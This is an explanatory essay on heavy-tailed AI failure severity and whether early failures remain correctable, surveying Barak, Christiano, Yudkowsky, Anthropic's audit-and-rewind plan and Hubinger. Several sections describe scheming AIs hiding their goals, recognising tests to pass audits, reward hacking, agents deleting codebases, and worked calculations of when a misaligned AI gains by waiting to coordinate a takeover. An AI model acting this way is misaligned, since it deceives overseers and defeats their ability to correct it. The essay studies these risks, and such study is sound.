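# Heavy-tailed severity of AI failures and whether early failures stay recoverable

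## What heavy tails, near misses and irreversible failures are

AI systems already do harm in ordinary use. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) cite the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Autonomous cars have crashed, hiring and lending software has disadvantaged particular people, and models have leaked personal data.

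People who study AI risks disagree about whether future failures will resemble past ones. Some expect many small and medium harms, on a growing scale, that society survives, studies and fixes. Others expect a few rare events to do most of the total damage, and think at least one of them could leave nobody able to try again.

That disagreement mixes two properties of a hazard. One is how damage is distributed across events, which is the subject of the statistics of extremes. The other is whether people can recover from the damage and carry on, which is the subject of a much older theory about gamblers and insurers who go broke.

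### Thin tails, heavy tails and the exponent

The severity of a failure is how much harm it does, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. The tail is the high-severity end of a curve that shows the chance that a failure exceeds each level of severity.

In a thin tail, large events become rare at least exponentially fast as their size increases. The exponential distribution is the borderline case. If failures follow it and cost $1 million on average, about one in 22,000 costs more than $10 million, and about one in 490 million more than $20 million, so no single event can make up much of the total. In a heavy tail, large events become rare more slowly than exponentially, so a few of them can make up most of the total.

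*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the difference between thin and heavy tails with pairs of strangers. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, the most likely combination is two people of 2.05 metres each. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

The best-known heavy tail is the power law, or Pareto tail. Above some minimum size m, the chance of exceeding size x is

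P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−α)

The tail exponent α sets how fast the chance of exceeding a given size falls as that size grows, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. In Taleb's example, one person in 62.5 is richer than $1 million, one in 250 is richer than $2 million, and one in 1,000 is richer than $4 million. Each doubling of the wealth threshold divides the number of people above it by four, which corresponds to α = 2.

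The effect of α is easiest to see in the damage that the single largest event does. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the average size of a draw from a power law and the average size of the largest of n draws. (Newman's α describes the density of the distribution and is one higher than the α in the formula above.) For 1,000 events, dividing the average largest event by the average total gives the shares below. Under the exponential distribution, the largest of 1,000 events averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, times the mean.

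| Severity distribution | Average largest of 1,000 failures, as a share of the average total |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.75% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.9% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 2.8% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 8.9% |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 36% |

The last row is roughly the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the events cause four-fifths of the damage. We can infer little from the word "heavy-tailed" alone, because at α = 3 the largest failure accounts for hardly more of the total damage than it does under the exponential distribution.

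The 36% is an average over many batches of 1,000 failures, and the few batches that contain an extremely large failure raise it. In a typical batch at α = 1.16, the largest failure does only about a tenth of the damage, but in roughly one batch in ten it does a third or more.

With α below 1 things get stranger. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) sets out the relevant theorem: as events accumulate, the largest one's share of the total shrinks to nothing if and only if the mean severity is finite. Below α = 1 the mean is infinite, and the largest event keeps a substantial share however long the record grows. (Real harms have a ceiling, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive, so a literally infinite mean is a mathematical idealisation. A curve can still behave this way over the whole range that anyone has observed.)

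A distribution can have a heavy tail without being a power law. One example is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve. Newman thinks the abundance of North American bird species is probably lognormal. All of a lognormal's moments (the averages of the quantity, its square, its cube and so on) are finite, whereas a power law has finite moments only below order α. Yet the lognormal tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so it counts as heavy. Taleb warns that the lognormal can fool people because it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and a very thick-tailed one when its variance is high. Finding that a lognormal fits the data better than a power law therefore does not show that large events are unimportant.

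### Near misses, warning shots and failures nobody can correct

Suppose a hospital's software starts recommending ten times the right dose of a drug. If a nurse notices the error and gives the right dose, that is a near miss, an event that could have done serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. If several patients fall ill before the staff switch the software off and its maker repairs it, that is a survivable failure, one that does harm but leaves people able to correct its cause and try again.

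Either event becomes a warning shot if many people take it as evidence of a larger danger, for instance that dosing software in general is unsafe. This depends on the audience as much as on the event, so a near miss that nobody notices is not a warning shot.

The hospital recovers through its correction channel, the means by which people notice, stop and repair a failure. Here the channel consists of the nurse, the off switch, the backup records and the regulator. Containment time is the time from the start of a failure until it stops spreading. It includes detection and response. If the first wrong dose goes out at 9 a.m., the nurse notices at noon and the software is shut off at 1 p.m., containment takes four hours, three for detection and one for response.

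After an irreversible failure the ability to correct course is gone. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

A failure can be very severe and still be recoverable. Grey and Segerie's examples of catastrophes that allow eventual recovery include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They reserve the term "existential risks" for losses from which humanity could never recover its full potential. People could survive some of these losses, such as AI systems permanently disempowering humanity or a totalitarian regime becoming impossible to remove.

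Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on who has to recover. A fatal overdose is irreversible for the patient but not for the hospital. The collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 was final for the fund, but the financial system survived it. The dispute over AI is usually about whether society as a whole could recover.

### The gambler who can reach zero

Probability theory calls an irreversible failure an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. The standard example is a gambler who starts with $10 and repeatedly bets $1 on a fair coin. She can keep playing as long as she has money, but at zero she cannot place another bet. Against a house with unlimited funds, she eventually reaches zero with probability 1, even though every bet is fair and she never loses more than $1 at a time.

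Taleb uses a casino to explain why averages mislead such a gambler. If 100 people each gamble for a day and the 28th goes broke, the 29th is unaffected, and the average over the hundred is a good estimate of the casino's edge. But one person who gambles for 100 days and goes broke on day 28 can't play on day 29, so the average over a hundred separate people doesn't describe what will happen to her.

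Even when a bet looks attractive, the average outcome can be far higher than the typical one. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), by the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, considers a coin toss that turns each dollar of a player's wealth into $1.50 on heads and $0.60 on tails. Averaged over many players, wealth rises by 5% a toss. But a player who gets heads and tails equally often loses 10% of her wealth every two tosses, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 tosses, the average is about $130 for each dollar a player started with, and the typical player has half a cent. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that almost all players end up with a negligible sum, and the average is high because the wealth of a few has grown exponentially.

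Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply this to public policy in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Someone who keeps repeating a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures.

Ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk per exposure shrinks too slowly or not at all. If a gambler began with a one in 10,000 risk of ruin and learned enough from each round to halve the risk of the next, they could play forever with a total chance of ruin below one in 5,000. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI is about whether learning will reduce the risk quickly enough.

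Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does not fit on an ordinary scale of severity. Destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the system's future is lost too. That seems right, but they also treat the harm from ruin as effectively infinite, which is harder to accept. Any action with some chance of ruin would then be infinitely bad, and so would inaction if it also carried some chance of ruin, leaving no way to rank the two.

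### Tail shape and reversibility are separate

AI failures can form a continuum of harms and still have a heavy tail, though the debate is often framed as a choice between the two. A power law, for example, has a heavy tail but no gap between small events and large ones. Newman shows that it is the only distribution with the same shape at every scale, so if files of 2 kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 kilobyte, then files of 2 megabytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 megabyte. At α = 1.16, half of all failures are less than twice the minimum size, even though a handful of large ones cause much of the damage. People who expect a continuum and people who expect a heavy tail would therefore both predict a record of many small AI failures and no giant one.

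It is also a mistake to treat a heavy tail as the same thing as irreversibility. In a table that contrasts two types of risk, Taleb and colleagues put "thin tails" in the column with "recoverable" and "fat tails" in the column with "irreversible". They have a reason for this. Harm that spreads through a connected system tends to produce very large events, and a large enough event can bring the whole system down. Still, all four combinations occur:

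- **Thin tail, no point of no return.** Heart attacks across a country are an example. Taleb and colleagues observe that a single day could not, for practical purposes, account for 99% of a year's cases. Each death is final for one person, but the health system goes on treating patients and can get better at it.
- **Thin tail, with a point of no return.** The gambler who bets a dollar at a time belongs here. So does the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic. A hunting party could kill only so many birds on one trip, and the trips went on until there were none left.
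- **Heavy tail, no point of no return.** Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed a database of more than 200,000 complaints about cybercrime to the French Gendarmerie. The reported losses were heavy-tailed but had a finite mean, a necessary condition for insuring them. A large loss of this kind can ruin a firm, but the economy around it recovers.
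- **Heavy tail, with a point of no return.** Meteorites are the natural example. The diameters of the moon's craters roughly follow a power law, with far more small craters than large ones, and one large impact on Earth finished off the dinosaurs other than birds.

The second combination is easy to overlook in arguments about AI. Grey and Segerie describe systemic risks in which AI gradually undermines human agency as institutions come to depend on it. A society could lose its ability to correct course this way without suffering a large accident, and a severity curve built from individual accidents would not show this loss.

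### What is actually in dispute

People can expect both small and large failures but still disagree, first of all, about how heavy the tail is. Someone who expects AI failures to stay survivable can accept a power law with α = 3 and barely change their view. An α close to 1 would be much stronger evidence against that view, because a single new event could then exceed the combined damage of everything before it, and the total so far would be a poor guide to the total to come.

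People also disagree about whether small failures share their causes with large ones. If they do, engineers who fix the causes of small failures also prevent some large ones. If not, engineers may learn little about large failures from even a long record of small ones. Taleb complains that early in the COVID-19 pandemic many epidemiologists compared the risk of dying from the disease with the risk of drowning in a swimming pool. No amount of data on drownings would have revealed that one neighbour's infection makes the next neighbour more likely to fall ill, because one drowning does not make another more likely.

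*Distribution of AI failures leading up to AGI*, a short wiki note by IssaRice, considers the period before artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It describes a world in which weak systems fail in ways that are easy to detect, and people grow familiar with these failures and become complacent. A strong system then fails catastrophically in a way that is hard to detect in advance. IssaRice offers this as a hypothesis, without evidence, but it shows how a good record of handling small failures could make a large one more likely.

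The remaining dispute is whether some AI failures would end the chance to correct them. A count of past incidents cannot settle much of this, because a society that had suffered such a failure might no longer exist, or might no longer be free to act on what it had learned. The absence of such failures from the record could mean that they are impossible or that the first one has not happened yet. To tell which, people have to examine what an AI system would have to do to disable people's means of correcting it, and whether anyone could contain the failure before then.

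## The case that early failures are survivable and teach enough

People who expect AI failures to stay survivable don't, for the most part, think AI is safe. They think people will get a lot of practice on small failures before large ones become possible, and that the practice will be good enough. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. AI capabilities grow gradually, with no leap from harmless systems to unstoppable ones.
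2. When a weak system has dangerous tendencies, it fails in ways that people can see and that do limited damage.
3. These failures share causes with the failures of stronger systems, so people who fix the first learn how to prevent the second.
4. Developers and governments respond to what they see.
5. They respond quickly enough to correct each generation of systems before the next one becomes dangerous.

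The argument needs all five. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole chain only 33%. (Early failures could still stay survivable for some other reason, for instance because alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, turns out to be easy.)

Its defenders rely on different premises. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, relies mostly on the first two. He wrote *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) in reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI far more capable than any human would kill everyone. Barak thinks people will have many shots at getting AI safety right before a failure could end the world, but adds that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

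OpenAI takes a similar view. In a 2025 statement on safety and alignment, the company said it no longer expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one discontinuous moment, but saw it as a series of increasingly useful systems. Its accompanying policy, iterative deployment, is to release each system, watch what goes wrong in real use, and apply the lessons to the next.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano relies on the third premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that there will be a critical try and that people have to get it right, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that the question is whether they will learn enough. Sam Marks made the same point as Christiano in a comment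 on his post. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also holds that people can learn from any failure short of an existential one, including failed takeover attempts by AI systems.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) depends on the second and fifth premises, because the company plans to detect a misaligned model, rewind its training and try again. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) relies more on the fourth premise and on institutions outside the AI companies.

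### Gradual growth can still be fast

Barak bases the first premise on past progress in AI capabilities, which has been exponential but without sudden breaks. In 2025 he cited METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and read its results as showing that this length grows fourfold every year. At that pace, he expects noticeable gaps between AI that matches a top cybersecurity expert of 2025, AI that matches a top hacking team and AI that matches a leading state. Defenders would be using AI too. He also expects different skills to pass the human level at different times, so no single moment would separate ordinary AI from superhuman AI.

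A gradual cause can have a sudden effect, though. One commenter on Barak's post imagines an AI whose estimate of its chance of seizing power rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong. They could try to fool the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18 and they catch it. But they would run an 18% risk of losing control to get one observation.

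Barak answers that many copies of AIs from several companies would be making this calculation, and some of them would move early and get caught. This argument works well if the copies decide independently. If each of 1,000 copies had a 1% chance of giving itself away, at least one almost certainly would. But copies of the same model have learned the same things, so they might all decide to wait. Barak's point seems stronger for models from competing companies, which differ more.

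Another concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the objection that many safeguards work when the next generation is only slightly more powerful but fail when its power has no clear limit. The discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes a version of the worry in which progress stays gradual and predictable until a sudden jump.

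Barak replies that in a true runaway, training each more intelligent successor must take only a fixed fraction of the computing operations needed to train the model before it. If that fraction is one half and the first model takes eight months to train, the later ones take four months, two months, one month and so on, and the whole endless series takes 16 months. He sees little sign of such a runaway. Intelligence has so far come mainly from computing power, and large gains in computing power require new hardware and data centres, which take time to build.

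Sixteen months gives people much more time than if an AI became dangerous overnight, but the first three models take up 14 of those months, and all later generations have to fit into the last two. If people need even a few weeks to diagnose a failure, they will learn almost nothing from each of those later generations before the next arrives.

Christiano also expects AI to gradually get better at improving itself, much as human researchers improve it now. But he thinks the world could become unrecognisable within years, and possibly months, of AI having a large impact, so the first premise can be true and still leave people very little time.

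### Would weak systems give themselves away?

People can learn from AI failures only if they see them, and Barak considers what it would take for secretly misaligned systems to keep them from seeing any. He pictures AI systems rising through something like a career, from intern to junior employee to manager of other AIs, and perhaps one day to mayor of a town. Misaligned systems would have to seem perfectly helpful at every stage, hiding their intentions 100% of the time while still falling short of 100% at their other tasks. An AI that already ran a decent-sized company would have to pass up the chance to pursue its own goals so that a successor could take over the world later.

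Christiano makes the related argument that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which weeds out any system that hides its abilities while it waits for an opportunity. Marks adds that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch and study the deception.

Christiano's argument covers hidden abilities better than hidden goals, because a system with the wrong goals could do excellent work to stay in use. He accepts this, writing that above some level of capability, a very wide range of motivations would lead an AI to perform well in training to preserve its influence.

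One objection to Barak came from a co-author of his own paper on scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while pretending to comply. The co-author expects AI systems to get better at recognising when people are testing them, and companies to train directly against whatever misbehaviour they find. The measured rate of misbehaviour would then fall to zero, which would look like progress even if nobody had fixed the underlying problem.

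Another commenter on Barak's post makes the difficulty more precise by defining X as the capability level above which scheming AIs can reliably avoid detection, and Y as the level at which AIs could take over together. If Y is far above X, researchers can only study schemers below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. The schemers they catch may also not be representative, because they are the ones that hide badly.

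Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, and that the research may show them getting worse as models grow. But he expects people to notice the worsening. If AI is heading for an extinction event, he expects the harm it does to climb exponentially first. Events can count against this forecast, and the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, are at least the kind of intermediate failure it requires.

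One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, shares Barak's expectation of fairly continuous progress, but thinks it will be too fast for anyone to witness an AI that schemes against its developer, takes over the developer's data centre and then gets caught. If such incidents did happen repeatedly before the first successful takeover, this writer would accept that people had several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that power. The two therefore agree to some extent on which failures would be informative, but disagree about whether those failures will happen before a successful takeover.

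### What a small failure teaches about a large one

Carlsmith points out that a critical try is not alarming in itself. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one if the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries, because it almost never does. People have also got some very complex things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. He thinks the serious worry about AI is that no such setting may exist, particularly if the AI is working against the people who test it.

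Barak thinks such settings will exist, because each one will differ only a little from the last. He describes a sequence of problems in which people use what they learned from the earlier ones to solve the next. Christiano adds that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence grows. He sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that requires them to align a weak system and then hope that its good behaviour survives a drastic jump in intelligence.

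Some training methods work at a small scale and fail at a larger one. A commenter on Barak's post gives the example of training models against an imperfect measure of what people want. The models often look good after a little of this training, but with more they learn to exploit the measure's flaws. Barak agrees that things can get worse with scale, but says developers would see it if they kept measuring. He finds it implausible that a small amount of extra training after a long development process would suddenly make a model dangerous, as happens in the book's story.

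A different objection is that measuring may not be enough even if alignment methods transfer perfectly. Suppose a weak AI's goals differ slightly from humanity's, and a much stronger AI's goals differ by no more than that. The weak AI does a lot of vaguely helpful work, while the strong one pursues its goals so effectively that it gets rid of people. Both have the same flaw, but in the weak AI it never does enough harm for anyone to call it a failure. This seems to me the most serious gap between the second premise and the third, because people can't learn from a shared cause if they haven't noticed its effects.

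In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that they claim current alignment techniques will necessarily fail on superintelligent AI, which requires the techniques to be uninformative about such systems. A pessimist who says only that the techniques might fail doesn't need to claim that much.

When the argument resumed in 2026 under Yudkowsky's essay, one participant concluded that the disagreement had to be about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. The participant didn't think Yudkowsky's arguments could establish the amount, and Christiano's don't establish it either. Christiano lists reasons to expect progress, such as toy models of alignment failures and open theoretical questions that researchers can work on, but he states most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them.

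### Catching a bad model and retraining it

Anthropic has turned the optimistic argument into a procedure named after the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers take a model trained on a large body of data and fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest. During fine-tuning, they audit it with many methods at once, including interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it and try again. Monitoring after release gives them further chances to catch a problem.

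In a limited early example, Anthropic evaluated partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning the model earned a good score without doing the task as intended. The company adjusted its fine-tuning, which partly reduced the problem.

The plan assumes that the process will reach a model with no remaining warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The second assumption is more delicate, because each round also selects for models that the audits can't catch.

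Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose each of six audits catches 60% of misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If the audits are independent, about 0.4% of misaligned models pass all six. Now suppose the audits share a blind spot that lets 5% of misaligned models pass all six, while each audit still independently catches 60% of the rest. The table gives the chance that the first model to pass all six is misaligned.

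| | Half of attempts produce an aligned model | One attempt in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 0.4% | 29% |
| Audits with a shared blind spot | 5% | 84% |

The same audits can be reassuring or nearly useless, depending on how often training produces an aligned model. Anthropic acknowledges this, and thinks developers with excellent, diverse audits could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the audits much, while developers with only two or three audits could have problems after a few rounds. The more optimistic claim is possible, because if six independent audits each caught 90% of misaligned models, only one misaligned model in a million would pass them all. But this requires the audits to fail for different reasons, and a model that can tell a test from real use might pass several of them the same way.

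Anthropic has since applied the second premise to one of its models. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic argued in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in the model if there had been any. The strength of this argument depends on how well the audits would catch a model that was trying to pass them.

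Anthropic doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. It designed the bumpers for AI at roughly the level of human experts. It expects existing alignment methods to become less effective on systems that reason far better than people, and it accepts that such systems might get around the audits in ways no human tester had thought of.

### Whether anyone acts on the lessons

The people who defend the other premises give the fourth the least support. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. He concludes that the lack of an event that forces action makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem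 less.

Barak likewise concedes that people might watch failures grow, explain them away and end in catastrophe. Several of his commenters think this is already happening. One says that developers patch individual failures without fixing the underlying problem. Another wants companies to show near-zero rates of today's failures, such as AI agents deleting whole codebases, before they build anything stronger. This commenter sees no reason to expect methods to work in harder cases if they don't work in these easier ones.

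Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods can advance quickly while their use spreads slowly, because organisations have to change how they work and are especially cautious about adopting new technology where mistakes are dangerous. This gives institutions time to adapt. They favour policies that build resilience, strengthening society's ability to limit and absorb harm before anyone knows exactly what form it will take. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack even if no one understands the AI that carried it out.

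Resilience therefore relies less on detecting misalignment than Anthropic's plan does. But slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does little to slow an AI company that uses its newest model on its own research. Barak also thinks a future with no competition and only internal deployment would be risky. Outsiders would see few of the failures and get little practice defending against them.

### Just below full automation

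The timing problem is worst when AI can do almost all AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for self-improvement that covers fully automated AI research. At that level, OpenAI plans to halt further development until it has specified safeguards. Barak's co-author on the scheming paper considers a model just below that level, which could almost improve itself without human help. The co-author would be very surprised if people could risk deploying such a model and looking for failures in the real world.

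Barak's argument about hardware is a partial answer, since slower self-improvement leaves more time between generations. Christiano expects that AI that can double the pace of AI research will also greatly speed up alignment research, so safety work need not fall behind. Anthropic hopes to use early human-level systems to automate much of its safety research.

Both plans require people to trust, or at least check, the AI's research. Christiano thinks people can check it, because verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one in almost every field. Anthropic is more worried about sabotage, and says the outlook is poor if its automated researchers are misaligned and undermine the work. Faster safety research helps only if the previous round of correction produced systems that do the research honestly.

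Even a success at this stage has to carry over to the next. One commenter on Barak's post compares the situation to a repeated game that people can lose only once. In such a game, their long-run chances depend on how quickly the risk shrinks from round to round. Barak hopes that each model will be more aligned than the last. The *AI 2027* author replies that developers can confirm improvement only in the kinds of misalignment their tests detect, and that other kinds may be getting worse.

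## The case that one failure can end the chance to correct it

Yudkowsky agrees that people learn from mistakes they survive, but he thinks AI will soon put them in a position where one mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 3, he argues that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try at running a dangerously intelligent system, such as an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Developers can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, he says, but after a large enough error with a dangerous one, they can't use what they have learned.

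Yudkowsky accepts that alignment is possible. He thinks researchers with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. With a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, in six months. But he thinks real researchers get only one try, and they also face a deadline, because he expects five more groups to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first group that can. He thinks either the single try or the deadline alone would be a terrible problem.

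Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to having only one try. He gives no odds of failing it in point 3, but in later points he explains why good behaviour in safe conditions might not last in dangerous ones. Developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill them and then penalising the attempt, so they have to train it where misbehaviour is harmless and hope that what it learns still holds where misbehaviour would be fatal.

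He also expects many problems to show up late. One example is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. He guesses that about half of all alignment problems will first appear after AI systems have begun to disguise themselves this way, which would follow if disguise appears about as early as the average problem. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones, reproduce them realistically and find fixes that still work on stronger systems.

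### Three projects nobody could redo

Yudkowsky returned to the argument on 4 May 2026, this time relying on history, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Engineers had designed the lander to accept new software by radio so they could fix such problems, and in November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including any that would have fixed the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

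Yudkowsky uses the Viking lander to show that a correction channel doesn't remove the underlying danger. Nobody could reach the lander to repair it, so an error in the channel itself was final. He gives a similar answer to the proposal that several superintelligent AIs could police one another. He thinks the scheme is doomed, but his answer relies only on the point that nobody would get to try another if it failed. One reader fairly objected that better checks on Earth could have caught the Viking error. The example shows how much depends on the channel, but not that some errors are impossible to find in advance.

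Mars Observer is closer to that. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand how their models work inside far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

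A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay used cubesats, which are very small satellites, as a rough guide to how often beginners fail at this kind of work. Until about 2009, around half of them, including some university projects, never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%, which the engineer thinks is mostly because serious companies launched many identical satellites and universities bought components that had already flown. Earlier flights helped later ones a great deal when the hardware was the same.

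The Maginot Line is the example most relevant to the hope that people will learn from small failures, because a country at war survives many of them. France began building the fortifications in 1929 to keep Germany from winning before French troops had moved into position. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which planners expected to delay an invader by at least three days, and more probably a week. In May 1940 the German army got through the forest quickly enough to defeat France.

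Yudkowsky says it is a fallacy of composition to conclude that people can survive the failure of a whole project because they can survive errors in its parts. The founder of a shoe company gets many tries at designing a good shoe but usually only one at building the company. The French army could learn from losing a soldier or a skirmish, but France couldn't go back to 1929 and extend the Maginot Line.

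He argues that gradual change can also leave no time to correct a failure. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to study the first, find the flaw in its defences and rebuild them before the next arrived. This is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from gradual progress alone, but a weaker one to Barak, who expects the gaps between AI generations to be long enough for people to act.

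Some readers disputed the history. They said France built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army would meet it in one decisive battle. The line did this, but the army lost the battle. Yudkowsky answered that French war games had revealed the danger in the Ardennes and the high command had dismissed it. France had one chance at the campaign in both accounts, so the correction does not undermine his argument.

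A more serious limitation is that all three of the examples Yudkowsky chose are failures. They show that capable people can prepare carefully and still lose everything they staked, but they don't show how often this happens. The moon landing also had to work the first time, and it succeeded.

### How much practice is enough

Yudkowsky grants that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the experience of earlier probes. But he claims that NASA still had not learned enough, and that AI developers won't have learned enough either.

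One commenter separates the two adjectives in "first critical try". A try is first to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and critical if failure would be unacceptable. If ten identical capsules have already made the trip to the International Space Station, sending new astronauts in another is hardly a first try, though it is critical for the people aboard. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by running tests that closely resemble the real situation, or by adding monitoring and backups so that a failure isn't final.

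Realistic testing is unusually hard for AI because an AI, unlike a rocket, may try to work out whether it is in a test. The commenter asks readers to imagine spacecraft software with a variable that must be 1 in every test and is 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. An AI that can tell a staged test from real control of a research programme poses much the same problem.

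Even an honest AI might change between testing and use. Thousands of copies running a research programme would encounter ideas and arguments that were not in its tests, and some of these might change the copies' goals.

If researchers could read a model's internal workings well enough to catch it scheming, they could turn a critical failure into an ordinary, recoverable one. Another commenter expects that the company would then carry on, because otherwise a rival would catch up. The company would then face another critical try with a stronger model.

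The commenter who separated the two adjectives also expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI would help build the next. This commenter would give one try about a two-in-three chance of success if the only other difficulty were people's usual optimism about their own projects. At those odds, the chance of at least one failure is 56% with two independent tries and 70% with three. Taking into account poor scientific understanding, secrecy and competition between companies, the commenter puts the chance of failure on current plans at 80% or 90%. The commenter's estimates are personal judgements, and the tries probably wouldn't be independent, because developers who passed the first would know more at the second.

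Small steps also help only if the early ones provide information about the later ones. Suppose a physicist fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain yield would ignite the atmosphere. A participant in the discussion points out that it wouldn't help to test a weapon with a tenth of that yield, then two-tenths, and so on, because every test would look fine until the last. The physicist would learn much more by measuring how close each explosion came to igniting the atmosphere. Barak's hope that developers will notice things getting worse depends on their having a similar measurement for AI.

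### An AI that waits for its chance

Unlike a bomb, an AI that wanted control might choose when to act and wait until it was likely to succeed. In that case, people would see small failures caused by ordinary incompetence and eventually a successful takeover, with no failed takeovers in between. Someone who expected harm to grow smoothly would look for a medium-sized failure first and be reassured when none occurred.

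MIRI says a misaligned AI would want to give no sign of its real goals until it was almost certain to win. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that a deceptive AI has a reason to act early if another AI could move first or developers could replace it with a system that has different goals. But he argued that if all advanced systems share the same wrong goals, they can wait and then act together, which would be much harder to reverse than one system acting alone.

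An AI has less reason to attempt a takeover early if its replacement would share its goals. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance in a year. It gets one attempt and cares about nothing else. If there is a 50% chance that developers will have replaced it by then with a system that has other goals, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it acts now, with a 90% chance of failing and giving people a warning. But if its replacement would pursue the same goals, the AI loses nothing by being replaced and waits in both cases.

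Hubinger gives several reasons to expect shared goals. Copies of one model share them automatically. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could pass its goals on. Fine-tuning an existing model may leave its goals mostly intact, and a developer who repeats the same training process may reproduce the same mistakes. His main critic in the exchange doubts that systems fine-tuned for very different jobs would go wrong in the same way, and adds that humans often fail to cooperate even though they are also very alike.

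The critic also thought Hubinger was assuming a sudden jump from AIs that can barely deceive anyone to AIs that can coordinate a takeover. A third participant disagreed, arguing that taking over the world, deceiving people and judging one's own chances are separate skills. If all three improve gradually but the last two mature first, the first takeover attempt will probably succeed. The participant compares this to a mutiny, where discontent can grow slowly for months but the captain may get no warning, because the sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them to win.

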